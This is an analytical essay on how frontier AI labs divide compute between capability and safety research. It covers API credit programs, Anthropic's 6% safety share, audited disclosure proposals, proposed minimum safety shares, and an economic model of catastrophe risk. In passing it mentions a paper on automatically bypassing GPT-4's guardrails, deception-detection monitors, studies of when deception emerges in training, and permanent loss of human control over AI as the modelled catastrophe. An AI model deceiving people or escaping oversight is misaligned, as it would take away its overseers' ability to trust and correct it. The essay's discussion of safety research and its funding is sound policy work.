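A company that gives out API credits decides who gets help examining its own models. Outsiders can read the resulting papers, but they don't see which proposals the company rejected. Researchers who hope for more credits also have a reason to soften embarrassing findings, even if nobody at the company asks them to.

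The companies present this access as a public service. Anthropic has given selected safety researchers access to Claude since 2022, before it began selling the model. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* describes this access as part of the company's public benefit mission. OpenAI says it especially wants to support researchers with limited money. That is a reasonable defence, since some of those researchers could not otherwise do their studies, but losing the credits would also hurt them most.

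Anyone can buy access to a public model, so a university or charity could remove the conflict of interest in a small study by spending $1,000 to replace OpenAI's grant. Credits for machines create less of a conflict because a researcher can use Google's TPUs to study another company's open-weight model. Google also requires participants to share their research, which gives them a good reason to publish results that Google might not like.

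The Alignment Project separates the labs from the researchers by having a government body, AISI, run the competition. Much of the support is money that a team can spend with any provider. The separation is incomplete because the guidance lets each funder score applications by its own criteria. Anthropic was a funder from the start. OpenAI's membership became public on the day AISI announced the awards, so OpenAI may have had no say in the first round.

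Some of the project's advisers also have ties to labs or grantees. When the project opened, its advisory board included Zico Kolter, who was also on OpenAI's board. Such ties don't rule out critical research. Kolter had earlier helped write a paper, supported by the CAIS cluster, that showed how to bypass GPT-4's safety guardrails automatically. The advisory board also included Bengio, who has ties to LawZero, a grant winner. Under the guidance, the panel and the funders make funding decisions, and no role is mentioned for the advisory board.

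Labs can also influence which questions outsiders study. The Anthropic Fellows Program has provided funding and mentors to more than 200 people since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it, according to Anthropic. This is a lot of open safety research, but the fellows work on some of Anthropic's highest-priority questions. A researcher who thinks those are the wrong questions has to find support elsewhere, such as from the Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*. That programme offers grants, office space and compute at hubs in San Francisco and Berlin, and gives preference to people who will work there in person.

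Outside researchers find it much harder to work without a lab's help when a study needs the weights of a secret model. AISI says its own staff have priority access to top models, but in its guidance it promises grant holders only money, compute credits and expert help. An outside team with enough GPUs can examine Llama's internal activity, but it would need permission from OpenAI or Anthropic to do the same with either company's newest model.

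## Published figures on how AI labs split their compute

Until recently, outsiders had to rely on leaks and interviews to learn how much compute an AI company gives to safety research. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published its own estimate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that leading companies measure how much of AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies allocate compute.

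Days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown, and any such agreement would need something outsiders can check. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic considers compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Chips are easier to trace than good research ideas because they use electricity and cost money.

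### Anthropic's snapshot

Anthropic used about 6% of its AI R&D compute for safety research from July 13 to July 20, 2026, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Safety research made up about 12% of the compute used for AI-driven R&D. These figures imply that compute used for safety research was about twice as likely to go to AI-driven work as R&D compute in general. One possible reason is that large training runs, which use a lot of compute, mostly don't count as AI-driven.

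Anthropic calls these shares conservative. Its count of safety research excludes work that improves both safety and capability, and it leaves out a separate pool of compute that runs its safety classifiers, which screen for misuse. Anthropic also notes that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so a lab could have a fifth of its researchers working on safety and still report a safety share of 6%.

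The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which is only part of the total. Downing reports that more than half of Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to R&D. If July was similar, and if spending roughly tracks computing capacity, safety research got between 3% and 6% of the company's total compute. That is more than the 1% to 2% that former colleagues attributed to OpenAI's Superalignment team, but Anthropic's figure covers safety research across the whole company rather than one team.

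Figures from a single week can also be unrepresentative. In August, OpenAI cut the number of GPUs it used for reinforcement learning on its newest models by more than half within a week, so a snapshot of that work would have depended heavily on the date. Anthropic expects its own numbers to shift if companies agree to slow down.

Even a reliable series of percentages would be hard to interpret without the totals. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. If safety's share of R&D compute fell from 6% to 3% in a year when R&D compute quadrupled, safety researchers would still have twice as much compute as before.

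The 6% doesn't separate safety research by how long it takes, which is the more serious gap for a long project. It includes both a two-year series of training runs and an afternoon's test of a finished model, and Anthropic could move compute from one to the other without changing the figure.

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the numbers yet. The company plans to give independent evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. The evaluators would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor the measurements. IT之家 reports that Anthropic regards the measurements as prototypes, and that comparing labs would require common methods and independent checks.

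According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic also discussed rules that such measurements could support, including reserving compute for safety work and limiting the share AI research agents can use.

### A proposal for audited disclosures

Two months later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed a more detailed system. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argued that companies should regularly report how they use compute and let outside auditors check the reports. Almost any promise to slow AI development needs audited reports like these, because a company could otherwise break the promise on machines that auditors can't see.

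A week after that, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how a company could do it:

1. The company logs every workload, with the GPU-hours it used, the type of chip, the person or account responsible, and details such as the code, data or model involved.
2. It converts the different chips into one unit, estimates how much compute was idle, and sorts the rest into capability work and other work, using both AI and human reviewers.
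3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods and an estimate of the error.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The log also links each research job to any AI agent that started it and to any jobs it started. These links matter more as agents do more of the research, because a growing number of jobs may have no human author who can explain their purpose. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

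Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents can greatly change a team's apparent share of compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) compares chips by their peak speed at a common type of calculation and rates one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs at about 2.3 H100s. If a safety team has 1,000 H100s and a capability team has 1,000 of those TPUs, the safety team has half the chips but only about 30% of the computing power.

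The proposal includes two illustrative disclosures, one for a company that isn't slowing down and one for a company that is. Neither reports measurements from a real lab. The blog version, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), gives the full breakdown.

| Use of compute | Sample without a slowdown | Sample with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | About 1% |
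| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capability R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The 1% is what remains after subtracting the other figures in its column. The top two rows add up to the total for capability work, which is 66% without a slowdown and 20% with one. Larsen and Dean count customer use as capability work if the company later trains on it.

In this example, the slowdown frees 46% of the company's compute. Of those 46 percentage points, 32 go to serving customers, 7 to safeguard classifiers, and only 7 to non-capability R&D. A cap on capability research therefore doesn't guarantee that safety researchers get much of the compute it frees. Something similar happened at OpenAI in August, when other teams quickly took over the GPUs that new controls had freed.

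Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to game a weak audit. They estimate that additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%. They published the proposal quickly and say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

With an error of 6%, an auditor could tell whether capability work had fallen from 66% to 20%, but would be much less able to check on safety research. If the error is 6% of all compute, it is larger than the 4% that goes to non-capability R&D in the first sample, so the auditor couldn't tell whether safety researchers had 4% of a company's compute or almost none.

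Another part of the proposal might help more with long projects. Each report would describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capability projects, with larger projects more likely to appear. A project that used 1% of the non-capability compute would have about a 26% chance of appearing in any one report. With a report every two weeks, it would almost certainly appear at least once in a year. If the descriptions were specific enough, outsiders could see whether a company was still running a study it had started a year earlier.

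Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements have consequences. They suggest starting with the safety frameworks that large AI developers must publish under California's SB 53, then moving to financial disclosures or a dedicated regulation. Anthropic has already disclosed a simpler split in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed in October to sell shares to the public. The figures Downing reports come from that filing.

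### Deciding what counts as safety

Logging GPU-hours is mostly an engineering problem, but deciding which hours were for safety is harder because a lot of work serves more than one purpose.

A method for training a model to admit when it doesn't know something would make the model mislead people less often and also make it a better product. Anthropic leaves such work out of its safety figure, and Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capability work.

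How a lab classifies mixed work can affect its reported safety share more than the underlying allocation does. For example, a lab that used 6% of its R&D compute purely for safety, 14% for work that improves both safety and capability, and 80% purely for capability could report a safety share of 6% if it counted the mixed work as capability, 13% if it split it evenly, or 20% if it counted it all as safety. OpenAI never specified how it would count mixed work toward its 20% pledge.

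Evaluations are also hard to classify, because their purpose can depend on how people use the results. Suppose a company uses 50,000 GPU-hours to test whether a new model can break into computer systems. If leaders use the scores to decide whether the model is safe to release, the test looks like safety work. If engineers use the same scores to choose which version to develop further, it is also part of capability research. A log of who ran the test and when can't show how people use the scores a month later. And if the company had to run the test anyway before selling the model, a high safety share may mostly reflect the compute needed to release products.

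Interpretability research can change category when it succeeds. The compute researchers use to develop a tool for detecting deception counts as safety research. Once the company runs that tool on its customers' conversations, the compute probably belongs with safeguard classifiers, which Anthropic's 6% figure excludes. The published share for safety research could then fall because the research succeeded. If engineers also use the tool to find out why a model is bad at mathematics, some of the same work becomes capability research.

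In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the category's boundaries are too fuzzy for any definition to track the real effect of each activity. They want a definition that slows AI progress when companies obey it, still works when companies relabel what they do, and is simple enough for experts to apply consistently. Classifying everything an AI company does as capability work would meet all three conditions, but they prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can use the rest of their compute to improve safety.

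When in doubt, they would rather count harmless work as capability research than count capability research as something else. That makes sense if the aim is to slow AI development, and it also stops a company from inflating its safety share with ordinary product work. But it could hurt some safety projects. A team that trains a series of models to learn when deception appears might also discover a better way to train models. If an auditor classed the project as capability research for that reason, the project would have to compete with the company's next model for compute under the cap.

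Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible. They are right about the total, but the classification could still determine whether a small safety team can run its next experiment.

### A team that shortened its own horizon

Even a perfect classification wouldn't show why the mix of research had changed. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team was shifting from trying to explain neural networks completely towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

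The reasons were scientific. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a main defence.

A move towards shorter projects is therefore not enough to show that an allocation rule has displaced longer ones. Researchers may have learned that one approach works better. Andrew Dai described a different change at Google, where he said researchers chose short-term questions to get compute. Both changes could look the same in a published table. Eighteen months is also still a long time for a research project, since it spans six quarterly budgets.

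### What outsiders can estimate

OpenAI, Google and Meta don't appear to have published a comparable split. OpenAI has published how its allocation changed during the August restrictions and how much compute its new monitoring adds, but neither figure shows the share that goes to safety research. The R&D totals from MiniMax and Z.ai don't show that share either.

Without disclosures, outsiders can still estimate a company's total compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI began publishing estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. They cover all the compute each developer uses, rented or owned, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs. The figures below, in H100-equivalents, come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and the ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

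| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25 to 2.19 million) |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000 to 298,000) | More than 1 million |

Epoch AI estimated how many chips OpenAI has from the electric power OpenAI's data centres use, which OpenAI disclosed as about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. It assumed that OpenAI added NVIDIA chips in the same mix that NVIDIA was selling. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's cloud spending gave a similar figure, 1.64 million.

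Anthropic's figure is less certain because it relies mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference, and the known details of the data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic fit the memo's figure.

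It isn't clear what to count as Google DeepMind's or Meta's compute. Epoch AI tries to include frontier AI and basic research but exclude systems such as those that choose advertisements, and it doesn't know how much of DeepMind's compute supports Google's ordinary business. OpenAI and Anthropic present a similar problem because cloud companies also run their models on cloud machines for the cloud companies' own customers. A developer may earn money from those machines without being able to reassign them to research.

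Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers together probably used less than half. Most AI compute was therefore probably used outside these five developers, though that doesn't mean safety researchers could get it.

Estimates of a company's total compute can't show how much of it goes to safety. If OpenAI gave safety research 5% of its compute at the end of 2025, that would be about 87,000 H100-equivalents. The uncertainty range in Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total is almost 11 times as wide, so OpenAI could have doubled its safety compute or cut it to nothing without visibly changing the estimate.

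Multiplying a lab's total compute by a disclosed share gives a better idea of scale. If Anthropic has at least a million H100-equivalents and safety research gets at least 3% of its compute, its safety researchers have at least 30,000 H100-equivalents. In theory, that is enough to train ten models of 2.8 billion parameters in about an hour, which would take a university group limited to two H100s about 20 months. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs to train Astra, so 30,000 is modest by comparison. The same 3% could give a two-year safety project at Anthropic plenty of compute or too little, depending on how managers divide it among safety teams, and Anthropic hasn't published that split.

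## Proposals to reserve a minimum share of compute for safety research

Anthropic chose its 6% compute share for safety research and could cut it at any time without breaking any rule. Several proposals would set a minimum share.

OpenAI's 20% pledge was an early, voluntary version of such a minimum. According to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D spending should go to safety and ethical use. ICFG, a European think tank, recommended redirecting investment in compute to safety research and to large specialized models for scientific problems.

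These proposals set shares of different totals. If a company spends 60% of its compute on R&D, reserving a third of that for safety would take 20% of its total compute. That amount would grow as the company's compute grew, whereas OpenAI pledged a fixed amount.

### The AI Futures Project's minimum shares

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) contains the most specific proposal. The US government would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for "transparent safety research", or to donate the safety share to outside nonprofits. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. The percentages are examples, and the group says it worked out its ideas in less than a week.

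Anthropic gave safety research an estimated 3% to 6% of its total compute, so it would have to multiply that share by about four to eight to meet a 25% minimum.

The proposal requires the research to be "transparent" because safety research is hard to tell from capability research. A company would publish the code and results of everything it ran on the reserved compute, with limited exceptions, and auditors would mainly check that it had done so. If the company used this compute for capability research, it would pay the full cost while "sharing the benefits with all of its competitors".

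Too much openness could make the research less useful. If a team has to publish all its code, it can't use the company's production algorithms without leaking them, and may have to experiment on something less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm even if companies spent all of it on capability work. Auditors could let teams withhold more in particular cases. Once the system was producing safety progress without much capability progress, the government would raise the minimum to around 25%.

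A minimum share doesn't favour long projects over short ones, because a company could meet it entirely with quick tests. The AI Futures Project's preferred long-term rule, a cap on each company's estimated risk per month, could encourage long projects even less. The group admits that the cap "may not adequately incentivize long-run safety research". A company can keep this month's risk low without starting a two-year study. This is a reason to keep a minimum share alongside the cap.

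### Amodei's argument for buying time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) focuses more on time than on compute: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He thought the pause people proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer to "what would you do with the extra time?" The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous systems. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes an extra year or two from a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to advance alignment.

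A safety team needs GPUs to train its models, but it also needs time, because extra GPUs don't let it finish a two-year study in six months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, lists five principles for legislation. They include speed limits and pacing, but not a minimum share of compute for safety.

IFP, a US think tank, suggests incentives instead of a fixed share. If automated AI research passed a risk threshold, the incentives would encourage companies to move resources either to customers and new applications or to making further automation safer. A company might then move all of those resources to customers and new applications, and none to safety research.

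In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race he wants to slow. That is a good reason for outsiders to set and check any minimum share of compute for safety research, but it has little bearing on whether extra time would help safety researchers.

### How Gan models a lab

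Reserving more compute for safety research means taking it from something else. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether it should come from serving customers or from capability research.

The model covers a "takeoff period". It starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. Throughout, the lab divides its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

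x + s + i = 1

The baseline shares are 50%, 5% and 45%. Total compute, K, doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at this pace:

pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε

φ(F) is how productive research is when the best model has capability F, and it rises tenfold over the period because better models do research faster. The exponent ε is 0.5 in the baseline, so halving the research share cuts the pace to 71% of what it would otherwise be. Because compute keeps growing, this delays the end of the period by only 4.1 months.

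Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S:

growth of S per month = σ × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 5%))

σ is how much knowledge a month of safety work adds at the baseline share. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, for example what a lab learns from studying models it has already deployed. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Its monthly hazard, if it hasn't happened yet, is:

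hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × pace) × e^(−S)

The first term, h, is the risk from each month spent with a model of a given capability. The second, k, is the risk from each step up in capability, however long the step takes. Slower research adds months of the first kind of risk and leaves the second unchanged. Safety knowledge reduces both. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is:

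P = 1 − e^(−H)

A regulator chooses the shares that make P as small as possible within two limits. No level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay might let a rival overtake the lab. Customers may lose only a set amount of service, which in the baseline is 11.5% of what they would otherwise receive during the 18 months. The value of service rises with the square root of compute, so the regulator can take about 22% of customers' compute before reaching this limit.

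### Who should pay

Gan's Proposition 1 compares how much hazard is removed by taking compute for safety research from customers or from capability research. A given amount of compute produces the same direct increase in safety knowledge either way. Taking it from capability research also slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to build up before each new level of capability arrives but exposes the lab to the risk at each level for longer. Whenever the first effect is larger, taking compute from capability research removes more hazard than taking it from customers.

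In the baseline it is much larger, and compute taken from capability research removes 25% more hazard. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes, compute taken from capability research would remove less hazard instead, because the extra months would add more hazard through exposure than they removed through learning.

The choice between the two sources also affects how much customers lose. They lose service during the takeoff period if the compute is taken from them. If it comes from capability research instead, they wait longer for better models and for the compute that becomes free when that research ends. How much the second delay hurts them depends on how much of the freed compute can serve them.

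Gan considers two extremes. If customers can use all the freed compute, their share rises to 95%. If the chips are unsuitable for serving customers, their share stays at 45%. Anthropic's registration statement offers some support for both. The company describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" but warns that it could end up with infrastructure that doesn't suit its needs.

The table shows the effect of moving one more percentage point of compute to safety, starting from a safety share of 14.8% and a customer share of 35.2%.

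| Source of the compute | Hazard removed | Service lost (index units) | Hazard removed per unit of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers can use all freed compute | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they can use none of it | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking compute for safety research from customers causes the smaller loss in the first extreme, while taking it from capability research does in the second. The losses are equal if customers end up with 63.5% of compute after the takeoff period, which Gan calls the funding threshold. The compute should come from customers above this threshold and from capability research too below it. A higher threshold means capability research should contribute in more cases.

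| Assumption | Funding threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute | 97.4% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of compute | 46.6% |
| Three-quarters of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 75.2% |
| The value of service levels off faster (fourth root of compute) | 239.9% |
| The value of service levels off more slowly (power of 0.75) | 42.9% |
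| Customers may lose up to 34.5% of service | 106.5% |

If the threshold is above 100%, capability research should give up some compute no matter how much customers can use. A lab that already spends most of its compute on research slows only slightly when it gives up one percentage point. Each further unit taken from customers causes a larger loss than the last, so a regulator willing to impose larger losses will eventually take compute from research as well. The length of the takeoff period makes little difference.

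According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. In the model, capability research should give up some compute for safety once its share of compute exceeds 64%. Gan concludes from these figures that extra safety compute should come from slowing capability work. The conclusion is tentative because the 73% also includes free users, internal use and some safety research.

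The AI Futures Project's proposed minimums are mainly a way to slow AI down. Starting from Gan's baseline, they would cut capability research from 50% of compute to 5%. Safety would gain 20 of those 45 percentage points, and customers would gain the other 25.

### What the baseline rules achieve

The first three rules below leave capability research at 50% and take all the extra safety compute from customers, who lose the full 11.5% of service under each rule.

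| Rule | Safety share | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no rule | 5% | 75% |
| Constant share | 14.8% | 57.7% |
| One change during the period | 25.8%, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% | 51.0% |
| Twelve stages, research may also be cut | Varies | 50.1% to 51.0% |

If catastrophe has a 25% probability at full speed, the twelve-stage rule cuts it to 14%. With the baseline limit on lost service, the rule comes within one percentage point in both cases of the best rule Gan tested that can also cut capability research. When the limit is 69.1% of service, cutting capability research as well lowers the probability of catastrophe by a further 9 to 16 points.

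Most of the advantage over a constant share comes from allocating more compute to safety research early. Knowledge gained in the first month reduces the hazard in every later month, and customers lose less at the start because the models are weaker and total compute is smaller.

Under the rule with one change, Gan's formulas place the switch after about 12 of the 18 months. Safety teams would have a quarter of the lab's compute for a year and then lose four-fifths of that share at once. A team that trained its series of models in the first year would do well, but one still preparing its large experiment would have missed its chance to run it.

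The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI down late, and it objects to constant shares because most of the time they gain comes when models are still relatively weak. It assumes that, with spillover from safety work, the 5% left for capability research advances capability as much as 10% would. Under that assumption, Gan's formulas give a takeoff period of 28 months instead of 18, and about nine of the ten extra months come before capability is halfway to its endpoint.

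This disagreement depends on whether safety research becomes more productive as models improve. Gan assumes in the baseline that it doesn't. Increasing safety compute relative to customers' compute over time could make sense only if safety research became more than about three times as productive during the takeoff period. Amodei's comparison of today's models with those of 2023 suggests that productivity can rise a lot. If so, a lab that used most of its safety compute early would be studying less informative models.

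### Committing to a share early

A regulator would probably have to set a minimum before anyone knew how well safety research works. Gan models this uncertainty with 13 sets of assumptions about safety research. The regulator picks one constant set of shares for all 13, and Gan compares the result in each case with what a fully informed regulator could have achieved with the best constant shares for that case.

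In the ten cases where safety research doesn't advance capability, choosing the share early adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the probability of catastrophe under the baseline service limit. This is because the loss to customers and the dates when new capabilities arrive don't depend on how much the safety research achieves. The regulator therefore knows in advance which shares meet the limit, and the best of them hardly changes from case to case.

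The loss from the regulator's mistake rises to as much as 5.9 points when safety work also advances capability, with each unit of safety compute advancing it a fifth as much as a unit of capability research. Customers then get better models sooner and lose less service than the regulator expected. A regulator who had known this could have reserved a larger share for safety, so the mistake is to reserve too little.

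This exception may be the normal case, since the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capability work. In Gan's exercise, if customers can use all freed compute, learning whether safety work advances capability would remove the whole 5.9-point loss, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would remove none of it. The AI Futures Project's trial period with a 5% minimum could show whether safety work advances capability, because auditors would track how much capability progress came from the reserved compute.

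The early choice performs almost as well as the best constant share, but in the baseline a constant share is about seven points worse than the twelve-stage rule. If safety research is a quarter as productive as assumed, the probability of catastrophe stays near 97% even with the best constant share.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The model takes the starting probability of catastrophe as an input. The 75% figure comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it "for the sake of example". Gan treats it as the top of a range and also runs the model with 25%, 10% and 5%. The twelve-stage rule lowers 10% to 5.3% and 5% to 2.6%. In every case, the rule roughly halves the total hazard, H. This halving is the model's result, and readers can supply their own starting probability.

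The halving depends on σ, the productivity of safety research, which Gan also based on a judgment. The AI Futures Project guessed that a good system of risk limits could lower the probability from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, which is a different policy, and sets σ to match. The table shows the hazard that the resulting formula implies at a given level of capability.

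| Safety share of compute | Speed of learning | Months to halve the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 16 |
| 5% | 1 | 8 |
| 14.8% | 1.36 | 6 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5 |

It is a strong assumption that safety researchers could halve the danger every eight months with 5% of a lab's compute. If the pause lowered the probability only to 50%, the twelve-stage rule would reach 58% instead of 51%. In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, slowing capability research does harm because it adds months of exposure. Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), finds that in this case, compute minimums limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. A safety minimum taken from customers' compute would leave the probability unchanged.

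The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its full value as models improve, but a method for detecting deception in one model may fail on the next. If knowledge from the start of the period loses half its protective effect by the end, a constant safety share of 14.5% leaves the probability at 77%.

It is also unclear how quickly researchers could make good use of the extra compute. In the model, a lab can raise its safety share from 5% to more than a third immediately, with diminishing returns as the only penalty. Real teams have to hire people, design experiments and build software first. With the same staff, a jump from 5% to 25% would give each safety researcher five times as much compute. That would speed up learning by 62% in the baseline, or by only 19% with the weaker returns that Gan also tests.

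With those weaker returns, the funding threshold rises to 95%. If researchers can't do much with more compute, slowing capability research becomes the better way to reduce the hazard, because it gives them more time. That supports Amodei's emphasis on pacing.

### Objections to fixed shares

A company could relabel capability research as safety research to meet a minimum. Dean and Larsen warn that capability work can also be mislabeled without anyone lying. Mandatory publication makes relabeling less profitable, and the AI Futures Project would also give auditors full access to the records so that companies couldn't withhold capability findings. An alternative it considers competitive is to keep the research private and have auditors estimate how much the work would improve the company's own models.

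Publication doesn't ensure that the research is good. Like the infinite loops in Ai2's anecdote, large, uninteresting experiments could fill a company's quota, and the company could publish them all. Starting the quota at 5% limits this waste. Anthropic may already use about that much, so the first stage might change little there except what it has to publish.

Donating the compute to outside groups would keep the company's incentives from influencing how it is used, but might give those groups more than they could handle. Five percent of a million H100-equivalents is 50,000, more than 400 times the computing power of the Center for AI Safety's cluster. Outside groups would need years to hire the staff and build the software to use that much well.

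The period over which the minimum is measured also matters, as it does for Ai2's budgets. A minimum measured over two weeks would suit quick tests better than one large experiment, while a minimum measured over a year or more would let a company put off its safety work.

The most serious objection is that a lab with a safety minimum would fall behind rivals without one. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who split their spending between safety, which affects the chance of disaster, and performance, which determines how well they compete. If only one developer moves spending from performance to safety, it becomes less competitive. This is a good argument for applying a minimum to every company, as the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States.

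The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about four to eight months in raw capability, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US progress stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. It says the United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead. That may be sensible policy, but it makes the compute minimum less dependable for researchers, who could lose their compute halfway through a two-year project because of progress in China.

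Gan's model suggests a partial answer, since taking the minimum from customers' compute does not delay capabilities. However, the model assumes that the lab's compute grows at the same rate however much the lab earns. A real company that gave customers 22% less compute would probably lose revenue, and might then buy fewer chips for everyone, including its safety team.

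## One long safety project under each set of rules

A minimum share would apply to a whole company. Whether one particular study runs depends on the rules further down.

Suppose a team wants to learn when a tendency to deceive first appears during training. It needs ten months to write its software and prepare its data. It then plans to train six models one after another, each on 256 H100s for ten days, changing one training condition each time. The training takes 60 days, or 368,640 GPU-hours, and would cost about $740,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Based on the training times that Khandelwal and colleagues measured, each model could have around 60 billion parameters. The study may find nothing, and no product depends on it.

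The table shows what would happen to this study under eight systems. Few operators publish how they handle disappointing results, so the last column is partly inferred from how each system works.

| System | Who must approve it | How long the promise lasts | Who can interrupt it | If early results are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research leaders | One quarter | Executives | It needs a powerful sponsor to be renewed |
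| Google DeepMind | A senior leader, unless it fits in the individual pool | No published period | Leaders who need the chips for Gemini | It probably loses its chips |
| Meta's research clusters, 2023–24 | Whoever sets the project's quota | Seven days for each job | Any higher-priority job, after two hours | The scheduler ignores results, but the quota may shrink |
| Ai2 | The manager of its program | Until managers change the percentages | The scheduler, after each guaranteed period | Managers may cut its percentage |
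| University of Chicago | A faculty member, for access | 12 hours for each job | Interactive sessions | Nothing changes |
| INCITE | Peer reviewers, then the centres' managers | One to three years | Reviewers, once a year | It can continue if it met its milestones |
| Center for AI Safety cluster | Schmidt Sciences, through its grants, and the center | No end date, but no fixed amount | Other groups' jobs can delay it | Its place in the queue stays the same |
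| Alignment Project | A panel and the funders | 6 to 24 months recommended | The UK AI Security Institute, if milestones slip | Payment still depends on milestones |

### Where the study fits

Most of the places that would let the study run without interruption don't have enough computing power for it. Chicago's whole cluster has 140 GPUs. The computing would take ten and a half years on the four GPUs that a typical academic can use, and the models might not fit on them.

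The Center for AI Safety has given two different sizes for its cluster, 256 A100s and 80 A100s. The study would take 192 days on 80 H100s, but A100s take more than twice as long for this kind of training, so it would fill an 80-GPU cluster for over 14 months. Even with 256 A100s, the center would have to turn every other group away for months.

The study would use a tiny share of a large company's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the study would take about 0.015% of them for two months. If a company that size refused the study, the reason would be its priorities rather than a shortage of chips.

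The study is borderline for INCITE. If one of Frontier's GPUs does a fifth of the work of an H100, the study needs about 230,000 node-hours. That is above the level below which INCITE suggests looking elsewhere, but less than half of its smallest usual award.

An average Alignment Project grant would not quite cover the GPU rental, and the team also has to pay its researchers. The maximum grant of £1 million (about $1.3 million) would leave roughly $560,000 for everything else.

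### Promises, savings and interruptions

One of OpenAI's quarterly budgets is long enough to cover the 60 days of computing but not the ten months of preparation. The team would have to hire engineers and build software before OpenAI had promised it the GPUs, and the people who liked the idea in January might have other priorities by November.

INCITE commits computing time earlier and for longer, but the team has to wait to use it. The compute used to train notable AI models doubles roughly every five months, according to Allen and Taufer. At that rate, the compute used to train the largest models would nearly triple in the seven and a half months between INCITE's deadline and the start of its awards, while the team's six models stayed the same size.

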